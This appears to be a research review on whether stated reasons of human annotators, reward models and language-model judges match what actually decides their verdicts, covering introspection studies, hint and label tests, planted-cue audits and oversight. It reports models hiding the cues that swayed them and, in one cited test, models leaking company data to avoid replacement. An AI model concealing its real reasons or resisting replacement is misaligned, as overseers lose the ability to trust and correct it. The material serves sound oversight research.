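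On this view, people's reports are accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds like a good reason. A factual error in a chatbot's answer meets both conditions, but the answer's position on the screen doesn't. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

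People did much better in Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easier to achieve, but the averages without them were 0.75 and 0.82.

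Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for guessing the weights accurately. They did worse than the participants themselves, which suggests that the participants had some direct knowledge of how they had chosen.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues gave people a list of sensible attributes, whereas the shoppers would have had to name a cause that seemed absurd. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers are somewhere between these two cases. They can probably report that an answer was wrong or off-topic, but nobody gives them a list of attributes that includes length and bullet points.

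*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that sceptics about introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. People might then know how they decided without knowing what caused them to decide that way. This distinction may answer the sceptics, but it doesn't help much with training data, because a reward model can learn any cause that predicts the choices, including causes the annotators don't know about.

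### Explaining choices they had not made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how reliable people's reasons are in a preference task. Fifty online workers chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them it was the one they had selected. The workers failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps.

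In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised the rejected answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Swaps were easy to miss because the page showed only one answer. Comments that compare two answers, like those in HelpSteer3, might be harder to write for the wrong choice. Some justifications drew on the answer the participant had really chosen, so those participants evidently remembered something of it. The experiment shows that annotators can write a normal-looking reason that played no part in their choice, but not that they usually invent their reasons. A developer could not have filtered out the invented reasons by length or writing time, since neither differed from those of genuine justifications.

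### Do annotators explain in stable ways?

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who had labelled the same sentence pairs with e-SNLI's three labels and explained their choices. They agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 for each pair of annotators.

The team then tested whether a program could tell who had written an explanation. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, e, and did the same for the sentence pair, s. Explanations of the same sentences tend to resemble each other whoever writes them, so the team removed the part of e that points in the same direction as s:

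e′ = e − (e · s)s

Both lists are scaled to length 1, and e′ is rescaled afterwards. The program identified the right annotator 57.3 percent of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96.4 percent of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

Individual annotators have stable habits, but these are not necessarily stable reasons. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used words such as "might" and chose "neutral". Simple features of writing style identified the annotator from one explanation 50.2 percent of the time.

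The kappa figures cover only labels, so they can't show how often people who agree on a label give different reasons. There is indirect evidence that these people's explanations differ consistently. Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs of explanations that different annotators had written for the same label, rewarding the models for preferring those of one chosen annotator. The models became better at imitating that annotator. Again, the differences could be in wording, reasons or both.

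### The human ceiling

The best models' rationale consistency of about 0.4 on HelpSteer3 is hard to interpret because people's reasons differ too. Suppose an answer has six faults and each annotator writes down three of them at random. On average, a second annotator would mention half of the faults on the first one's list, so two careful people would score 0.5 against each other. A model that scores 0.4 would then be nearly as good as a person, but it would be far behind if people scored 0.9 against each other.

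"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a model can score higher than a typical annotator. In the example, a model that lists five of the six faults would score 0.83 on average.

The same is true of labels. HH-RLHF is a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers. According to Wu, the researchers who created it agreed with its annotators 63 percent of the time, and Wu's own participants agreed with its labels only 56.1 percent of the time. If each person gives the majority's answer with probability q, independently of the others, two people agree with probability:

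q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 0.63, q must be about 0.76. A model that always predicted the majority's answer would match about 76 percent of individual labels, which is more than another person would match. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate.

### Finding what predicts the choices

Morris and colleagues could estimate weights because they had chosen the nine attributes themselves. With chatbot answers, nobody knows in advance which attributes matter. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, a study first released in October 2025, find them in three steps:

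1. They convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This forces each feature to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's actual values.
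3. They estimate how well each remaining feature predicts the annotators' choices, allowing for length.

The first two steps don't use the choices at all. The third fits this equation:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The fitted parameters are α, β and γ, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length.

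The team applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. The table lists some features from five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
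|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice on mindset | +17% | 15% |
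| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The sustainability result looks like a shortcut. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators presumably objected to answers going off topic. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when someone asks about it.

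The LMArena result shows that reward models learn from such patterns. LMArena users, who vote between pairs of chatbot answers, often preferred an unsafe answer to a proper refusal. A reward model trained on their votes scored 8.9 percent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 percent. After the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, the score rose to 46.2 percent, and overall performance did not fall.

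### Do these features match the written explanations?

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, but the method never used those explanations. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the roughly four features active in that pair. The explanation matched at least one in 60.4 percent of pairs, compared with 33.3 percent for four random inactive features.

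The high match rate for random features suggests that many matches are loose. If a third of explanations would match by accident, about 41 percent match for some other reason, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 is roughly 0.604.

Even a good match doesn't show that the annotator gave the real reason. A feature is active because the two answers differ in that respect, whether or not the difference affects anyone's choice, so the test shows that annotators often mention real differences between the answers. To find out whether those differences affect their choices, researchers could compare how often each annotator cites a feature with how strongly it predicts that annotator's choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with homes.

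Movva and colleagues have already estimated some of these individual effects. Community Alignment annotators strongly prefer bulleted lists overall, for instance, but an estimated 18 percent prefer paragraphs. Comparing these estimates with the same people's explanations would show whether they are aware of their preferences.

However, Movva and colleagues caution that a feature may predict choices without causing them. The method could also miss an annotator who chooses purely on accuracy, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to reflect whether it is correct.

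### Criteria with human names

Instead of discovering features afterwards, developers can build named criteria into a reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, did this with ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second component reads the user's request and decides how much weight each rating should get. The final score is:

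R = Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢv)

Here rᵢ is the rating on criterion i, gᵢ is its weight, and v is the verbosity rating. The developers set each λᵢ so that the corrected rating is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They hoped people could use the ratings to see why an answer scored well, and so notice a bias if, for example, 60 percent of a score came from length.

One researcher tested the ratings separately and described the results in an online post. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only one of the 19 criteria passed the test for predicting human choices. On RewardBench, whose pairs mostly isolate one ability, 17 passed. On pairs from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with separate ratings for five qualities, 18 passed. The table shows how often the criterion for each of those five qualities favoured the better answer. The last column covers pairs whose answers differed clearly on that quality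 and little on the others.

| Criterion | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, one quality differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The contrast between one criterion and 18 is exaggerated. The post describes the one success as the only criterion "above chance", but the pass mark was 65 percent, higher than the 63 percent agreement between people on HH-RLHF. At least three other criteria scored between 56 and 62 percent, too high to plausibly be luck with 800 pairs. The count of 18 can't have been based on the same pass mark, since four of the five criteria in the table's middle column fall below it.

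The post also uses some criterion names that ArmoRM doesn't. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model's documentation by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists all 19 criteria, and "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" are not among them. The post calls the criterion that passed on HH-RLHF "readability", but the only readability criterion on the list is for code. Some of the results may therefore belong to criteria other than those named. The five criteria in the table are on the list, but ArmoRM learned them from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with the same five ratings, so HelpSteer2 is not a fully independent test.

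The results for those five still illustrate how to test whether a criterion measures what its name suggests, which is separate from whether people choose on that basis. The verbosity criterion favoured the chosen answer in only 39 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, but its name could still be accurate, because people may have preferred the less wordy answer. When the answers differed mainly in wordiness, the criterion favoured the wordier one 95 percent of the time.

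A criterion can pass the first test and still not be a separate reason. Across 1,600 HH-RLHF answers, the helpfulness and correctness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94. So if helpfulness accounts for most of an ArmoRM score, a reader can't tell whether the answer was useful, accurate, or had some other feature that raises both ratings.

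## Whether a model's stated reasons decide its answer

Like ArmoRM's ratings, written explanations don't show which feature of an answer decided the verdict. A judge with high rationale consistency may still have based its verdict on length. Rewarding good explanations doesn't solve this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification added afterwards.

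Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons decided its verdict by adding a hint to the prompt, editing the model's reasoning, or altering one feature of an answer.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

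Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. It was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 35.5 percent for hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

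These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice Anthropic's figure, possibly because the hints were more explicit. A different way of classifying the traces raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 percent.

Some of the switches may also be unrelated to the hint, since even an irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer. The hint about an earlier conversation produced 650 switches in 5,976 runs. If an irrelevant sentence would have moved 3 percent of answers to the same option, the hint did not cause about 179 of the 650 switches, and a faithful trace would not give the hint as the reason for those.

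The hints in these tests are also unusually easy to notice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used cues about the user's views. In one scenario, the question is about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the model either reads a short summary of the user's politics or has to infer them from emails or browsing history. The cue comes either in the user's message or through a software tool. The team checked whether the trace included a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the cue.

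All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the user's views, and also when the cue came through a tool. The gap between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A judge that favours long answers is also responding to a cue that nobody has stated, so tests with explicit hints may overstate how complete its explanations are.

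*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A hint might lead a model to reconsider one option and find a good argument for it. That argument would then help decide the answer, even though the explanation doesn't mention the hint.

### Labels that sway judges

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on six language models acting as judges. Each judge chose between two answers and briefly explained its choice. The researchers attached an invented label to each answer, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing.

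The table gives some of the results. The net shift is how much more often a judge chose the first answer when that answer had the first label listed than when it had the other label.

| Labels | Type of text | Judge | Net shift in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | Creative | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Creative | Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% |
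| Human or language model | Creative | Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Black or white author | Factual | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift, so Claude-3-Haiku changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 creative pairs. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. A recent date may be a fair reason to trust a factual answer, but it is hard to see why it should make a story better.

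The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, but swapping the labels made little overall difference to its choices. Mentioning a cue is therefore poor evidence that a judge used it.

These judges are old by current standards. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges, including newer ones, by adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer without changing the answer itself. With the explanation, the judges rejected the answer about 13 percentage points less often on average, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected it more often.

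That study also used empty explanations, with the same format but no support for the answer. A judge accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation, and 10 percent when they came with an empty one. Without the empty explanations, the whole change would have looked like the effect of persuasive content. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found something similar for judges that work as agents. A note asserting that the work had a particular fault moved their verdicts far more than a request to check for it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

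A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compare the explanations a judge writes without labels and with false labels, using only cases where the verdict stayed the same. If the false labels change the reasons in these cases, at least some of those reasons probably didn't determine the verdict.

### Edits to a model's reasoning

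Hint tests show what an explanation leaves out. To test whether the stated reasons affect the answer, researchers edit them. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

Cutting and corrupting answer different questions, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains. Cutting the reasoning shows whether the model needs it to reach the answer, and inserting an error shows whether the model follows it when it is wrong. Suppose a generative reward model writes that answer B gets a date wrong and then prefers answer A. If it still prefers A after someone deletes that sentence, it didn't need the sentence. If it still prefers A after someone changes the sentence to blame A for the error, the stated reason has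 little control over the verdict. (The model might also have noticed that the edited sentence was false, so a control edit would help here too.)

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasons into the reasoning traces of three models. They used 50 requests for lists that nearly always include a certain item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted text told the model to leave Einstein out, for either a hostile reason ("I hate human") or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). The team then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

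| Model | Item still listed, hostile reason | Inserted reason given when asked | Item still listed, plausible reason | Inserted reason given when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted text, all three models listed the item more than 99 percent of the time, so reasoning in a trace can decide an answer. When asked, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as covering a range of fields.

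The paper is inconsistent about whether the team asked this question only when the item was missing. If they asked it every time, some of the answers explain an omission that never happened. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in 56.4 percent of the plausible cases, so its rate of giving the true reason could be as high as 35.3/56.4, or 63 percent. The same correction raises its rate for hostile reasons to only about 7 percent, so that rate is low either way.

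The experiment shows that models can follow reasons that researchers write into their traces. But a model might write its own reasons after it has in effect settled on an answer, and inserting new reasons wouldn't reveal that.

### Changing one feature of an answer

A reward model that outputs only a score has no reasoning to edit, so researchers edit the answers it scores, as they did with mathematical solutions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three language-model judges this way in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the models' judgments with the majority judgment of three people on each of 100 pairs per feature.

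Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The reward models disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The language-model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

A strong response to a feature isn't always a mistake. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of pairs, because people liked the lists too. Editing a response can show that list formatting raises its score, but we need human judgments to tell whether it should.

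It is also hard to change only one feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of changing length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day, so a judge might prefer it for the extra information rather than its length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed the correction that Bharadwaj's team used, which is to rewrite each answer twice. They tested it on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. The two ways of estimating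 the effect of the vowel are:

one rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

two rewrites: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Comparing the original with one rewrite makes the vowel look harmful, when the typos actually caused the difference. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer because the typos are fixed in both. On several leading reward models, this method found much smaller effects for length than simply comparing the scores of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly a product of the simpler comparison.

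The correction works only if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a model tends to add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten one.

### Features inside a reward model

All of these tests require someone to think of the cue first. Looking inside a reward model can suggest cues that nobody had in mind. The online post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to do this with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to pairs of answers, to break the model's internal activity into features. They then removed features one at a time to see how the score changed.

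Several of the features that lowered the score responded to parts of web addresses, such as the "://" after "https". When given a question, the model scored a made-up web address below an irrelevant fact about Paris. A reader of the post then searched the training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 examples and only in the preferred one in 199. A rule against web addresses would pick the preferred answer in 83 percent of those pairs, although a web address is sometimes what a user needs.

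Removing a feature inside the model also leaves the text unchanged, so it avoids the side effects of rewriting. But removing the five strongest web-address features didn't close the gap in scores, so other parts of the model must also have contributed.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features, so each feature's contribution to the score is known exactly. The features' names are less certain because GPT-4o chose them after reading passages that activated each feature. It named one feature "Calculations and programming", but two of the three passages shown for it end with a boxed final answer. The feature might respond to the box rather than the calculation, and removing the box from some answers would help show which.

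### An audit with a planted cue

With natural data, it is hard to tell where a model's preference came from or how strong it should be. In the training data for the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer had it. Nobody knows whether this slight imbalance caused the models' preference for jargon, or how often the jargon came with better content.

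A developer can avoid this problem by planting a cue. Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs of answers with human choices and comments. In each pair, the team adds a horizontal line under the first sentence of one answer, and in 95 percent of pairs that is the answer people preferred. No comment mentions the line, because the team added it after the comments were written. The team trains a reward model on these pairs, then takes 200 new pairs with the line in one answer and moves the line to the other answer.

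Suppose 60 verdicts flip. As a control, the team makes an equally small edit that carried no information in training, such as adding a blank space, and 10 verdicts flip. The effect of the cue is then:

60/200 − 10/200 = 30% − 5% = 25 percentage points

With 200 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 32 points if we treat the two rates as independent. If none of the 60 explanations mentions the line, around 50 of them leave out something that affected the verdict. Those explanations may still give reasons that affected it, since a verdict can depend on both the line and an error in one of the answers.

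Moving the line might change the score in every pair but flip the verdict only where the answers were close in quality, so the 25 points don't measure how much of the model's judgment depends on the cue. The team should also train a second model on data with the line placed at random. If moving the line flips 60 verdicts in that model too, the preference for such lines was already there and didn't come from the planted pattern.

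A planted cue is useful because we know it should have no effect. The annotators never saw it, and it makes no answer better. But a verdict that flips because of a list might reflect a preference that people really have.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind, though on models that answer questions instead of judging answers. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions with "(Reward: 5)" beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 16 percent for models trained without the tags. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word had just as strong an effect. When the questions had no tags, the models trained with tags still got 72 to 78 percent right, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that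 they followed the tags.

Using mathematics questions, they also varied how often the cue was right. The models' reliance on the cue rose steeply as it became more accurate, and was halfway to its maximum when the cue was right about 86 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the model. A cue that is right 95 percent of the time could therefore affect models quite differently. A control model trained only on general instructions, with no tags, still followed the misplaced reward 59.7 percent of the time, which shows why the second model in the invented audit matters.

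Finding a planted cue shows only that an audit can detect that cue, and natural ones may be much harder to find. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an audit for irrelevant features that caught both of its planted cues and wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria. But its statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 other criteria known to be irrelevant, and left the rest to a later review step. Checking the audit only on planted cues would have made those tests seem far more reliable than they were.

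Other tools search the data for naturally occurring cues. *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusals, headers and length helped predict the preferred answer in RewardBench 2, without anyone listing these features beforehand. Such a search shows which shortcuts are available in the data but not which ones a given model uses, so each shortcut would still need a swap test.

A developer also can't run the planted-cue audit on the reward model it plans to release, because the audit could teach that model to favour horizontal lines. The developer has to train a separate copy, and the result shows how readily models trained that way pick up a cue nobody mentioned. The released model may rely on different cues.

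## What the mismatch means for oversight that relies on human reasons

A reward model that relies on a cue missing from people's written reasons does less harm if people can check the work of the model it helps to train. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check, and some plans for it depend on human reasons.

### The case for supervising reasons

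In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for supervising how a model does a task rather than the result. Ought was building an AI research assistant at the time. They start with tasks whose results arrive too late to train on. If a model forecasts a vaccine's effects over several decades, nobody can score the forecast in time to improve the model, but people can judge the work behind it. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

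Their main example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system would search for studies, then check whether each one covers similar people, is a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each step without knowing the final answer.

They also expect supervising results to encourage cheating. Training on results rewards anything that raises the measured result, and a capable enough system may raise it by tampering with the measurement. A system gains less from tampering if people reward it for steps that make sense before the results are known, but it could still learn to produce steps that only look sensible.

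OpenAI gave a more practical version of the argument in 2025. A person can't realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. But many models write out their plans in ordinary language before they act, and a second model can read those plans and flag misbehaviour.

Training on human reasons helps with oversight only if the trained model or judge applies those reasons, including on tasks that nobody labelled. Splitting the work into steps still relies on this assumption. In the iron example, the component that judges risk of bias would be a network trained on people's judgments. Suppose people label 2,000 trials, and the well-run ones mostly appeared in famous journals. The component could learn to go by the journal, do well on similar trials, and then accept a biased trial because it appeared in a famous journal. But smaller steps make this easier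 to catch, because a researcher can swap the journal names and see whether the judgments change.

Earlier results on the assumption are mixed. OpenAI's process reward model, trained on PRM800K's mathematics problems, kept its advantage on new questions from science and mathematics exams. But when Wang and colleagues trained a judge to match HelpSteer3 comments, its reasons on creative writing came barely any closer to human ones.

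### Do reasons carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Better evidence comes from experiments on how AI assistants behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) worked with model specs, which are documents describing how a developer wants its model to behave. They first trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained an assistant's preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The documents for one copy explained that the assistant values affordable things, and those for the other that it values American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses those preferences.

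The team then asked both copies about other subjects. The first copy's answers favoured cheaper art, transport and clothing, while the second's took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Both copies had been trained on the same conversations about cheese, so the difference must come from the documents. This is unusually direct evidence that stated reasons can determine how a model generalises.

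The team also ran a more realistic test, in which a model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by taking harmful actions, such as leaking company data. The example conversations in training were short chats with no tools or emails. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
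| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents' advantage shrank as the number of example conversations grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents. Li's team notes that the test is then too easy to distinguish the methods.

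Another comparison suggests that some of the benefit comes from detail. The team wrote a spec with five rules and two longer versions of about equal length, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other adding more specific rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the five rules alone. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fault fell from 20 to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with extra rules.

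*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared training on behaviour alone with training that also included reasons. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a chance to act unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival system. Although the transcripts closely resembled the test, the rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

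The two sets of transcripts may have differed in more than their reasons. To get the second set, the team gave the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave final decisions to people, and removed them before training. These instructions could also have made the responses more cautious or better written.

The team also wrote a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself has no chance to misbehave. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice helped as much as about 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. This result is harder to explain by the training data's resemblance to the test.

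Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash and got more mixed results. Training on conversations improved behaviour on all four of their safety tests, while training on documents helped on most of them. Their early document-trained models could name the intended values but didn't reliably act on them. Kutasov's team, by contrast, found that models that recalled Anthropic's principles better also tended to behave better.

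*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) covers the case where a model sees only behaviour. In one experiment, a teacher agent had a full list of safety requirements. The researchers trained a student agent on the teacher's actions in 24 kinds of task without giving it the list, then tested it on six other kinds. The failure to generalize described in the title is what one would expect if actions alone do not determine the reasons behind them.

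These experiments support the assumption for general principles, which can shape what a model does in situations unlike its training when they are explained at length. But none of the teams used annotators' comments on particular examples, and all of them measured behaviour without testing which cues produced it. A judge model trained on comments about chatbot answers may still fail to apply the same standards to a chip design.

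### The cost of human reasons

Reasons take longer to record than labels, and the people best placed to give them are often expensive. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra burden is small because developers often ask for reasons anyway, to make annotators think more carefully. Their own creative-writing data suggests that it isn't always small. Three annotators labelled each of 350 examples, and the team kept only the 207 on which all three agreed, so each example kept required about five sets of annotations.

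*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tries to get more from each comparison by letting people give several safety reasons for choosing one recorded stretch of an agent's behaviour over another. The researchers measured the burden on real users as well as the agent's performance, which few studies of human reasons do.

The volume of work to judge is a bigger problem than the price of each comment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluation gets more expensive as models write longer reasoning and take more actions per task. People can comment on a sample, but a trained judge has to handle the rest, and the judge's usefulness depends on whether it applies the reasons people gave.

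Writing the reasons down once, as general principles, takes much less work than writing them for each example. In Kutasov's study, people supplied a document on how Claude should behave, and Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice based on it.

### Shortcuts in reasons written by models

When a model writes the reasons, it can add patterns that nobody intended. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated examples of it doing so. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable by itself, but so many of the requests were unclear that "always ask" fitted the data nearly as well as "ask when the request is unclear".

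The team therefore searched the data for such patterns before training. A language model read batches of examples and listed recurring features, and another step counted how common each was. The researchers then removed the examples with a given feature and trained again. Removing answers that opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the user cut the model's use of such openings from 52 to 41 percent. Removing answers that opened by validating the user's emotions cut those openings from 26 to 20 percent.

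Filtering therefore removed only part of each habit. It also had almost no effect on the results of a test of whether the model confirms a user's delusions, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed both habits. A search of this kind will probably find repeated phrasing more easily than a repeated mistake about which reason matters.

The quality of model-written reasons also varies a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. When they skipped this step, the rate of harmful behaviour on the test was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

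Wang and colleagues argue that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because even the best models recover only about 40 percent of human reasons. This isn't strong evidence, since nobody knows how many of those reasons another person would recover. Lai and colleagues' policies also improved with reference reasons written by a model. A better argument for human annotation is that people need to check whether models' reasons have drifted from what people care about, because a model with the same habits may not detect the drift.

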